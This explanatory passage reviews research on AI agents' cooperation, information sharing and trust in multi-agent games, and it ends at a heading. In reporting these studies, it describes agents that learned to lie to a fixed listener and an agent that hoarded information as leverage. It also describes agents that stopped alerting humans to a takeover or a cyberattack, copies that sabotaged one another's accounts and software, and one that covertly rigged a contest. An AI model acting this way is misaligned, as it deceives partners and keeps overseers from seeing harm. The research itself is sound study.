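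In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. How much each agent valued each item was hidden from the other. They took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and both got nothing if they ran out of time. The time limit varied at random, because with a fixed limit the agent making the last offer could demand nearly everything.

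Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, and joint-reward agents earned the sum of both agents' values. Some pairs could see each other's binding proposals, while others exchanged only non-binding symbols. The table shows the value each type of pair obtained, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77 | 75 | 87 |
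| Joint reward | 95 | 99 | 92 |

The symbols did not help the selfish agents, which mostly repeated one symbol regardless of the items. Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from their messages, a task where chance accuracy is about 20 percent. For selfish pairs, its accuracy was 21 percent for the first agent and 25 percent for the second. For joint-reward pairs, it was 26 percent for the first and 81 percent for the second. In the joint-reward pairs, the second agent had learned to state its values, and the first used them to work out the best division.

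Selfish agents did better when they could see proposals because an accepted offer binds the agent that made it. Cao and colleagues suspect memory would also help, since their agents could not remember earlier games and so could not punish a partner for lying.

Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, but their experiment doesn't show this because it tested only purely selfish agents and agents with identical rewards, not agents whose interests partly overlap. They cite Crawford and Sobel's model as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, but in that model information sharing survives a moderate bias. Communication also helped the agents with identical rewards only slightly, because they achieved 95 percent without it.

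In another experiment, Cao and colleagues put a joint-reward agent in a community of ten partners, half of them selfish. A useful language emerged in only one condition, when the agent had no name tags to tell its partners apart. They suggest that agents with name tags could sort selfish from cooperative partners without listening to them. Even without the tags, different pairs used the symbols in different ways.

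*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) covers partial conflicts of interest. In its main game, the sender and the receiver have targets on a circle, b degrees apart. At b = 0 their interests are identical. At b = 180° the targets are opposite each other, so each degree closer to one is a degree further from the other, and the game is constant-sum. Ordinary learning algorithms produced communication even when the agents partly competed, whereas earlier studies that used standard RL had reported only negative results for competitive agents. The amount of communication was proportional to how far the agents' interests agreed, and at 180° the messages carried no information.

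Earlier failures do not show that selfish agents cannot learn to share information. *Emergent Communication under Competition* also distinguishes communication from manipulation. This distinction matters when interests diverge, because a sender that changes the receiver's behavior may have informed it or merely manipulated it.

### Rewarding influence instead of success

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get selfish agents to communicate by changing the reward for their messages. They used two social dilemmas in which agents collect apples. In Cleanup, an agent has to clean a river for apples to grow, and in Harvest, agents share a limited supply. Each agent saw only part of the map, and the game rewarded it only for the apples it collected itself.

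Jaques and colleagues trained the part of the network that chose messages with an extra reward for changing what others did. For a message m from one agent to another, the reward is

c = Σ p(a | m) × log[p(a | m) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over the listener's possible actions, p(a | m) is the probability of an action after the message, and p(a) is its probability averaged over the messages the sender might have sent. Suppose a listener would otherwise go left half the time, but goes left 90 percent of the time after the message. With base-2 logarithms, the message earns about 0.53 bits. A message that changes nothing earns zero.

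In both games, agents with this reward learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training than agents whose messages were trained only on the reward for apples. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the part of the agent that writes messages no reward for apples. Agents that were influenced more by others' messages also tended to earn more.

The reward has no term for honesty. Jaques and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because the listener is rewarded only for apples, so it learns to ignore messages that don't help it find them. This protects the listener only while it keeps learning. In Trust-and-Split, the listener, GPT-OSS-120B, was fixed, and the agents that learned to exploit it kept lying to it successfully.

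Lazaridou and Baroni distinguish positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender knows or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. The influence reward measures only positive listening, while the classifier in the negotiation game measured positive signalling. CoSIR's information rewards come closer to covering both, because they require a true report and credit its effect on an ideal listener's beliefs.

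### Withholding with nothing to gain

Unlike language models, these agents started without a language and learned everything from their rewards. A language model's earlier training may have given it habits that appear when the payoffs don't favour any particular behaviour.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) created such a situation in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a language model play employees of a company for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information initially divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks that each require four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. Requests and replies are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy.

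An agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so sharing information does not affect that revenue. This is the supplier game with w = 0. However, every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system, which corresponds to w = 1. The best policy is to ask for everything needed, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Agents that follow this policy complete about 204 tasks.

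Yadav and colleagues automated each side of the exchange in turn to find out why groups fell short. With automatic requests, a program asked for every missing piece of information and the agents decided whether to send it. With automatic sending, the agents had to ask, but the program always supplied a true answer.

They also tried three remedies while leaving both sides of the exchange to the agents. In the first, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information shared, a tenth of a task's $10,000 value. In the second, they hid the other agents' revenues, and in the third, they explained the best policy in the instructions. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of perfect play.

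| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic sending | Payment | Hidden revenues | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 | 55 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 | 65 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 67 | 58 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 | 57 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 | 32 | 37 |
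| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 | 21 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 10 |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both did poorly, but for different reasons. o3 asked and submitted almost perfectly when a program supplied the answers, but it did no better when a program made the requests. The problem was mainly what its copies sent one another. Flash sent information readily when asked but didn't request enough of it.

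The agents' private reasoning supports this reading of o3. Yadav and colleagues searched it for mentions of withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39 percent of o3's entries but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining and agents earned nothing by hoarding information.

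The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Automatic requests should have made its job easier, but its score fell from 50 to 17 percent. Yadav and colleagues attribute low scores in this condition to withholding, but o3-mini still answered 77 percent of requests, and its reasoning hardly ever mentioned withholding. It also submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it had every piece, compared with 95 percent without automatic requests. The volume of requests may have distracted it, so this test does not cleanly separate unwillingness to share from lack of skill.

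Paying agents to share information nearly tripled o3's output but did little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already sharing. Each payment was worth a tenth of a task, but a task needs four pieces of information, so it could earn the senders up to $4,000 in total.

Hiding revenues helped o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because seeing the revenue board had led them to compete. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with revenues hidden. But this condition also removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier reasoning, so the effects may not come from hiding revenues.

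In another test, Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents without changing the incentives. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 65 to 51 percent of perfect play, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 79 to 73 percent. Coordinating a larger group apparently takes more skill, even when all the agents want the same result.

More capable models did not reliably cooperate more, but eight models are too few to rule out a link. All eight date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. None had been trained on this game, so the results show how models behave by default, not how cooperative training could change their behavior.

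### Recognising which fact matters

In that game, agents could see from the directory whom to ask and from their tasks what they needed. Agents in a hidden-profile task aren't given either piece of information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a test on newer models. Groups of four agents discuss a choice between two options, in matters such as hiring, investment or buying property, and then vote.

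In 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option by majority about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. After discussion, most of these groups still reached the conclusion suggested by the facts their members had in common. A single agent with all the facts was right close to 100 percent of the time, so the models could solve the problem once they had the information.

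An agent has to notice that a fact only it knows could change the decision, and the others have to give that fact enough weight to abandon an apparent consensus. Anthropic reports failures of both kinds. Agents either never mentioned a private fact or did not press it once the group had formed an opinion.

Scores on such tests depend heavily on how researchers design the tests. The low scores of most Claude models therefore don't mean that they are worse at sharing than the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which got 64 percent on HiddenBench before any CoSIR training. Comparing Claude models on the same task is more informative, and Mythos 5's lead shows that large gains are possible without any change in incentives.

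### Incentive, habit and skill

The payment experiment gives a rough idea of how much the lack of a personal incentive matters when there is no conflict of interest. Across the eight models, groups averaged 41 percent of perfect play at baseline and 53 percent with the payment, which closed about a fifth of the gap. Spelling out the best policy closed about a quarter of it without changing anyone's payoff. Most of the gap therefore remained even when agents lost nothing by sharing and were paid for it, though a larger payment might have closed more, and the share closed varied greatly between models.

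Lack of skill explains only part of the remaining shortfall. o3 could play almost perfectly and had no reason to withhold information, but it still treated information as something to trade. This looks more like a habit carried over from other settings than a response to the payoffs. Skill was the larger problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rarely asked for enough information, and for the Claude groups that overlooked or dismissed the decisive fact.

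Conflict of interest limits how much information even perfectly skilled agents can share. In the parts example, however skilled the agents are, cheap talk can remove at most 81 percent of the error at a bias of 50 parts and none of it at 250. Greater skill may even reduce sharing, since a more capable adviser learns sooner that exaggerating benefits it. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol already adjusted its help almost exactly to its own payoff.

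Training that rewards useful messages, such as CoSIR, helps most when agents have similar interests and mainly struggle to notice, ask for or believe the right facts. When their interests diverge further, agents also need binding offers, repeated interactions or evidence that others can check.

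## What happens to learned cooperation when the payoffs change

As the supplier game showed, agents trained on a joint reward can behave identically until the payoffs change. Some may then keep helping even though it lowers their own payoff, while others stop.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a joint reward, then tested successive versions of it in games where cooperating can be risky or reduce a player's own payoff.

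### One reward for up to nine agents

The model has 120 billion parameters and plays every role in a small company. One copy, the CEO, reads the task and hires up to eight other copies as specialists with different job descriptions. The agents share files, post on a message board, send private messages and can read all of each other's reasoning and writing. Training ran for 200 steps in 147 environments, on tasks such as rebuilding software libraries, betting on sports and writing research reports.

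If agent k's actions bring in a reward of rₖ, every agent learns from the total,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

The training procedure compares this total with the totals from other attempts at the same task and gives every agent the same credit. Agents learned little from this plain team score in the comparison with CoSIR, but Zarov and colleagues used it on a far larger scale, with about 3,200 attempts per step at first and up to 14,400 later. A time limit gave the agents a reason to divide the work, and small penalties discouraged faulty tool use and hiring too few specialists.

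With that much data, agents trained on the team score did learn teamwork. The average score on 16 unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10 percent of team attempts at the start of training and in almost 60 percent near the end. The share of companies in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. The trained model also did better as a company than as a single agent, mostly because a company could write more. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole company closed about four-fifths of the gap.

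### Five games outside the training set

Zarov and colleagues then took ten versions of the model, from step 50 to step 200 of training, and had copies of each play games it had not trained on.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among the n players, so a player gets back r/n for each token it contributes and loses 1 − r/n. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, for example, a player loses 0.6 for each token it contributes while the other three gain 1.2 in total, which makes the game a social dilemma. Some versions add a punishment stage, in which players can fine one another. In this example, a fine of more than 0.6 for each withheld token would make contributing the better choice even for a selfish player.

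The model's contributions first rose and then collapsed, but only without punishment.

| Measure | Early (step 50) | In between | Late (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, no punishment | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Contributions with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Agents choosing stag | 98% | steady fall after step 100 | 56% |
| Tokens spent against the other team | 56% | about 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
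| Survivors in a crew of eight | 5.23 | 5.60 at steps 186–190 | 5.10 |

Every version began the public goods game generously, but the versions differed in how long they stayed generous. At step 100, nobody contributed in the last round in 23 percent of runs, and from step 150 onwards this rose to 71 percent. A developer who stopped training at step 100 would have concluded that a joint reward makes agents more generous, but stopping at step 150 would have led to the opposite conclusion. The first and last versions contributed almost the same amount, so this game shows no lasting effect.

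The decline in the stag hunt was more consistent. In this game, eight agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hare is always worth 4 tokens, while a stag is worth more, but only if at least six agents hunt it. Everyone does best if all eight hunt stag, so the agents' interests don't conflict, but each agent who hunts stag risks too few others joining. Groups of early agents succeeded in an average of 2.97 out of 3 rounds, and groups of late agents in 1.47.

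An agent that chooses stag needs at least five of the other seven to do the same. If each chooses stag with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, enough will do so 97 percent of the time. This falls to 85 percent of the time if the probability is 80 percent, and to only 34 percent if it is 56 percent. In that last case, stag is worth the risk only if its payoff is about three times that of hare. A late agent therefore had good reason to be cautious, but only because the other agents were cautious too.

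The agents' written reasoning fits this account. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84 percent to between 96 and 100 percent, while openly self-interested language did not increase. In one run at step 180, an agent noted that only four of the eight had chosen stag in the first round, and it chose hare as the safe option.

Part of this caution may come directly from training. To train agents to grow a sum of money, Zarov and colleagues used a scoring rule intended to make them more averse to risk. They do not test whether this carried over to the stag hunt, but a model that has practised avoiding ruin when betting could well prefer the guaranteed payoff of hunting hare.

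In another game, eight agents in two teams divided their tokens between keeping them, helping their own team, harming the other team and contributing to a pool that benefited everyone. Early agents used more than half their tokens to harm the other team. Training on a joint reward reduced this, and later agents mostly stopped. They kept much of what this freed up, raising the share they kept from 20 percent to around half. The pool for everyone never received more than 1 percent, so the training did not make agents generous towards the other team.

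In the harshest scenario, a crew of eight had too little air, and two had to leave, and almost certainly die, for the other six to survive. In the early versions, more agents left than necessary. Later crews lost fewer lives unnecessarily, partly because agents chosen by lot more often accepted the result. But in two of the 30 runs at step 200, most of those chosen declined to go, nobody volunteered and the air ran out. One agent chosen by lot offered to leave if the group thought it should, but the group never decided. In a milder game about a shared fishery, agents at every stage asked for roughly the sustainable catch, and the fish never ran out.

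Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the agents' cooperation more conditional, without making them either selfish or devoted to the group. The agents kept cooperating where a rule enforced it or where it benefited them within the game, and cooperated less where it depended on trust. The punishment results and the stag hunt support this interpretation. The late recovery in the public goods game and the falling number of needless deaths fit it less well.

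### Refusing without reporting

Three further scenarios tested whether the agents would protect people outside their group. In the first, they could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report for a product that could catch fire. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack to get credit for an impossible task. Zarov and colleagues modelled these scenarios on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

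| Scenario | Refusal at every stage | Reported to humans, step 50 | Lowest point | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | all agents | 100% of runs | 7% or less from step 100 | 7% or less |
| Falsified report | at least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170 | 53% |
| Cyberattack | all agents | 77% of runs | 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |

The agents refused to do harm throughout, but in two scenarios they almost stopped telling anyone about it. They generally still recognised the problem. In the takeover scenario, 88 to 98 percent of agents considered overriding the committee. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in nearly every run until late in training, falling to 70 percent of runs at step 200.

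Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting an outsider. The time limit may also have contributed, since reporting takes time the company could spend earning rewards. Reporting fell most steeply between steps 50 and 100, as contributions to the public goods game rose to their peak. An agent can therefore become more generous within its group while becoming less open with its human overseers.

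The falsified report is an exception. Reporting there returned to 68 percent at step 190 before falling again, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The cyberattack results for the last three versions tested have a flaw, because the agents applying the pressure ran on a different version of the model than in earlier tests. Reporting had already fallen to almost nothing by then, so this does not explain the decline.

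### What ordinary training does to cooperation

These experiments show how the agents changed, but not how much of the change came from the joint reward. Zarov and colleagues did not train a second model on the same tasks with competitive rewards, or train one alone with the same amount of computing. The time limit, the batch size and the mix of tasks also changed during the run. Any long period of reinforcement learning might have had similar effects.

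Evidence from other models makes this a serious possibility. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven model families: the original model, trained only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers; and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. None of this training tested joint rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several games with one another and could see up to 40 past rounds.

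The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices. In each cell, the first number is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and the second for the least favourable.

| Game | Original model | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8, 57.2 | 43.2, 33.7 | 42.2, 31.4 |
| Shared resource | 68.0, 65.6 | 31.4, 27.1 | 23.6, 19.5 |
| Donation | 54.3, 54.3 | 15.9, 13.4 | 11.7, 8.7 |
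| Volunteering | 80.6, 70.2 | 51.9, 42.3 | 46.0, 33.8 |
| Threshold project | 87.2, 87.3 | 80.8, 75.0 | 85.2, 76.4 |

In the public goods game, contributors got back 0.8 of a token for each token they contributed under the favourable payoffs and 0.4 under the unfavourable ones. The original models hardly reacted to the lower return. The trained models contributed less to begin with, and their contributions fell further when the return was lower. In the threshold project, which resembles the stag hunt, the trained models also became more cautious as the reward for success shrank.

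In the donation game, the original models gave about 54 percent of the time at every payoff, which is close to a coin toss, so the first column should not be read as a stable commitment to cooperate. The models may have made little use of the payoffs. Ordinary training may therefore reduce cooperation partly by making models better at estimating what each option is worth.

Longer histories also reduced cooperation more in the trained models than in the original ones. When Liu and colleagues let the agents see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 point in the original models, 8 points after training on demonstrations and 11 points after training on preferences or rewards. Most of the extra decline therefore appeared after the demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. InternLM2 was an exception, as its original model declined more than its trained versions did.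 Liu and colleagues suggest that cooperation may fall because a longer history contains more betrayals to react to, and each reaction gives the partner another reason to withdraw.

The study was limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, and each version played only copies of itself, so a less cooperative version also faced less cooperative partners. In single decisions with no history, the models in the last column contributed 8.6 points more to public goods than those in the middle one, but this difference disappeared in repeated play. Liu and colleagues followed one of the seven families, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training stages, and a later round of instruction-following training raised its cooperation again. Reinforcement learning does not have to make models less cooperative, and a joint reward could still have slowed the decline.

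### Cooperation as a goal and as a strategy

Conditional cooperation can come from an agent that values the common good but fears being exploited, or from one that cooperates only as long as doing so raises its own score. The last round of a repeated game helps tell them apart. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperators earn 3 points each per round and a lone defector earns 5. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, while defecting only in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because the partner has no chance to retaliate.

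If both players reason this way, they earn 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 points each. But if both are certain to defect in round 10, cooperating in round 9 can't secure cooperation later, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Economists call this backward induction. Two players who follow it to the end defect from the start and earn only 10 points each.

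*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models in this situation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and about 57 percent of the time in the last. Google's Gemini 3 Pro began at 87 percent and stayed above 54 percent through round nine, then never cooperated in round ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

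Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned trust and reputation until the last round, then turned to strategy and defection. A test that ended after nine rounds, before this shift, would have made the model look like a reliable partner. The model stays honest while the relationship continues, but becomes a risk to a partner sharing private information as soon as it can predict the end.

Claude's behaviour is harder to interpret. The study describes its cooperation as a terminal value, something it pursues for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction. Results from Liu and colleagues are a reason for caution, because the effect of expecting another round differed between games. They told their models either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99 percent probability. In the public goods game, average contributions were almost the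 same, at 73.7 and 73.2 percent. When deciding how much of a shared resource to take, the same models showed restraint 43.9 percent of the time in the last round and 59.0 percent when they expected another.

The same models would therefore seem to value cooperation for its own sake in one game and to use it as a strategy in the other. Their last-round contributions in the public goods game also fell when Liu and colleagues showed them records of earlier rounds, although the records could not change what a token was worth. Last-round cooperation could reflect concern for others, but it could also reflect habit or a failure to notice that no later round can reward it.

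A model's tendency to cooperate may not carry over to its next version. Using the same payoffs for every model, the comparison of providers found cooperation rates of 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, two small models from different generations. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8 to 57 percent. A firm that has tested its agent's cooperation would need to test it again after every upgrade.

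### Learning cooperation from examples

An alternative to rewarding cooperation is to show a model examples of it, including examples in which cooperation brings no advantage. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Only Align Once* with the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Team members discuss their choice and then vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Defecting therefore earns a team 3 points more than cooperating, whatever the other team does. In the last round all payoffs are ten times as large, so defecting earns 30 points more.

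Hsing and colleagues first had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play thousands of games against nine kinds of opponent. They kept only the examples in which it cooperated and argued from the common good, regardless of how the opponent had behaved, and discarded those that argued for retaliation. They then used supervised learning to fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to imitate the remaining examples, with no reward for winning or anything else.

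Teams of five trained models cooperated in 95.6 percent of rounds, compared with 24.8 percent for teams of five unmodified ones. A single trained model, which Hsing and colleagues call a seed agent, raised cooperation to 62.2 percent in a team with four unmodified models. When the seed agent could state its vote but not its reasons, cooperation dropped to 38 percent, so most of its influence came from its arguments. Teams fine-tuned on general reasoning problems instead cooperated only 31 percent of the time, so the content of the training examples mattered.

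Hsing and colleagues tested whether the cooperative habit would last under different payoffs by moving the trained model to Sugarscape, a simulation of 100 agents on a grid. Each agent needs both sugar and spice to survive but uses up one much faster than the other, so agents have to trade. After agreeing on a trade, an agent can deliver the goods or cheat. The researchers gave every agent a prompt that described it as an exploiter that put its own interests first.

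| Result | Unmodified agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trades | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that did not starve | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
| Wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

The trained agents had never seen this game and still cooperated against their instructions. This looks like stronger transfer than the joint reward produced in Avalon-M1-Mini, but the two tests differ. Every agent in a Sugarscape population had the same weights and the same prompt, so trained agents traded only with each other. Hardly any of them exploited others as instructed, and honest trade was also the best way for such a population to survive. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether trained agents would keep cooperating with partners that try to exploit them.

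One reason for doubt is that Hsing and colleagues discarded every argument for retaliation from their examples. This taught something close to unconditional cooperation, which earns nothing against a partner that always defects. Advantage Alignment, by contrast, makes an agent's cooperation depend on how its partner has treated it.

Hsing and colleagues came closer to this harder test by placing trained agents with an altruistic prompt among unmodified agents with a neutral one. Trades between the two kinds succeeded about 80 percent of the time, but the success rate between neutral agents stayed near 35 percent, about as low as without any trained agents. When half the population was trained, the overall rate between neutral agents rose only to 38 percent, although it reached 55 percent late in the simulation. Unlike a team discussion, a private trade lets a trained agent reach only one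 other agent at a time.

The method can also promote defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent on arguments for defection, it cut cooperation among copies of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 62 to 13 percent. An agent that ignores its prompt can also fail an operator who has a legitimate reason to want a tough negotiator.

### When earlier games teach distrust

Experience with competitive payoffs can also carry over to games in which cooperation would earn more. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tried to teach four language models to cooperate by taking them through games of increasing difficulty. The models played two three-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a three-round public goods game before a final test, a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, summarized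 the strategic lessons, and the four models then saw the summary in their prompts.

The agents earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4 percent less than the 211.7 earned by agents with no preparation. Agents that played the same games in random order earned 14 percent less than the unprepared agents. Those that played only the short public goods game first earned 6 percent less, though that difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

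Backward induction leads to defection in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, and the agents learned this and applied it too widely. One agent decided to defect in the first round of the final game because its lessons had led it to expect mutual defection. It did not consider that the new game was longer and allowed players to punish free riders. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62 percent of the reasoning they examined.

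Madmoun and Lahlou then repeated the whole sequence but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully. Pessimism almost disappeared and earnings rose to 251.1 tokens, higher than with no preparation. The written lessons, rather than the games alone, therefore caused the pessimism and lower earnings. However, they report a cooperation rate of zero with both the original lessons and the neutral advice, so the difference in earnings must come from something this rate doesn't measure, such as partial contributions or the cost of punishment.

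This experiment is evidence about what agents carry over from text in a prompt rather than from rewards, because no model's weights changed. It suggests a risk for agents that keep notes on past dealings. An agent that summarises a week of hard bargaining as "others always defect" may apply that rule in its next cooperative project.

Letting the agents talk worked better when their interests did not conflict. In a four-player stag hunt with four different models, cooperation rose from zero to 48.3 percent when each could send one word before playing. In the public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, because agents that signalled goodwill became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions to 100 percent and earnings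 rose slightly. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns a full token to the contributor for every token contributed, so contributing no longer conflicted with self-interest.

People also carry habits from one reward scheme to the next. In *Cutthroat Cooperation* (2006), Johnson and colleagues switched the rewards of human teams partway through an experiment. Teams found it harder to move from competitive to cooperative rewards than the reverse, and those that began as competitors continued to share less information after their rewards became joint. If language agents behave similarly, the order of training matters, and starting with competition is riskier. The analogy may not hold, because people may hold a grudge against particular teammates, whereas a model can meet a new partner with no memory of the last one.

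### Agents with incompatible instructions

Outside games, payoffs usually change because one agent's owner wants something that another's does not. Anthropic created such a conflict with three copies of the same Claude model. Each had four hours to rewrite the same Python server software, but each was told to use a different new language. None knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could end up running, so the agents' literal goals were completely opposed, but they shared an interest in avoiding a fight that could leave the server unusable for everyone.

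All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own software as a rival's. Although these were copies of one model with the same training, and presumably the same general disposition to be helpful, incompatible instructions were enough to make them work against each other.

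Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model, and how the conflict ended depended strongly on the model. Most trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. The agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions, removed their malicious code, left one another notes of apology and often asked a human to step in.

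The same model, Opus 4.6, cooperated in more than half of the final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating in a game with two labelled options is a poor guide to behaviour in a real dispute. A player in the game is told the payoffs and can see the other player's move, whereas an agent on the server first had to realise that it was in a mixed-motive game and that what looked like an attack could be another agent following orders.

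The 98 percent also includes some runs in which a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a contest and keep whichever version of the software performed best. The agent working in the language Rust proposed measures that looked neutral but that it expected to favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be too obvious about it. Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

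## What happens when a partner lies or exploits

The three agents on the server clashed because they had conflicting instructions. A partner can also mislead an agent when both are officially working toward the same goal. An agent is easy to exploit if it believes every partner, but it loses the benefit of cooperating if it believes none of them. The right amount of trust depends on how often reports are false and how much harm a mistake would do.

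### How much lying an agent can tolerate

Suppose an agent receives a report and can either act on it or do nothing. Acting gains G if the report is true and loses L if it is false, and doing nothing earns 0. If a share q of such reports are false, acting earns on average

(1 − q) × G − q × L,

which is positive only when

q < G / (G + L).

If a success gains 1 and a mistake loses 9 (G = 1, L = 9), a partner is worth believing only if it lies in less than 10 percent of its reports. If G and L are both 1, the limit is 50 percent. A partner that lies in one report out of five is therefore worth believing in the second case but not in the first.

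The table compares what two agents earn per report when G = 1 and L = 9. The first acts on every report. The second keeps a record of each partner and acts only if less than 10 percent of that partner's reports are false. The figures assume the second agent already knows its partner's record.

| False reports | Acts on every report | Acts only below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
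| 20% | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −4 | 0 |

If every training partner is honest, only the case in the first row occurs. Blind trust and careful trust then earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour careful trust, and if keeping records takes any effort, it favours blind trust. Joint-reward self-play works this way, and CoSIR goes further by scoring listeners as if every report were true.

A few liars are enough to change the incentive. Suppose one training partner in 20 lies half the time and the rest are honest. An agent that trusts everyone averages 0.75 points per report, while the careful one averages 0.95. But only 2.5 percent of all reports are false, well below the limit, so an agent that cannot tell its partners apart should still believe every report. An agent learns useful caution from training with liars only if it can identify them.

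### Following the anti-expert

When several behaviours earn the same reward in training, which one a network learns depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts with (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). In a new situation, the system may then keep its skills but use them for a goal its designers did not intend, which Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization.

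One of their examples is about trust. An agent in a three-dimensional game had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each game. It gained points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner, a scripted expert that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes left partway through. The agent got no points for following the expert, but following was the easiest way to discover the order. The trained agent usually got the order right on the first try.

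Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, although it could see its own past rewards. They found that the agent's skill at following made it do far worse than moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. A careful agent would have followed the anti-expert until the first penalty and then explored for itself.

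This agent was rewarded only for its own visits, so training with partners that are always right is enough to produce blind trust, even without a joint reward. However, the result comes from one small agent that was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have strengthened its tendency to follow. The anti-expert was also a fixed script that was not designed to seem reliable.

### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

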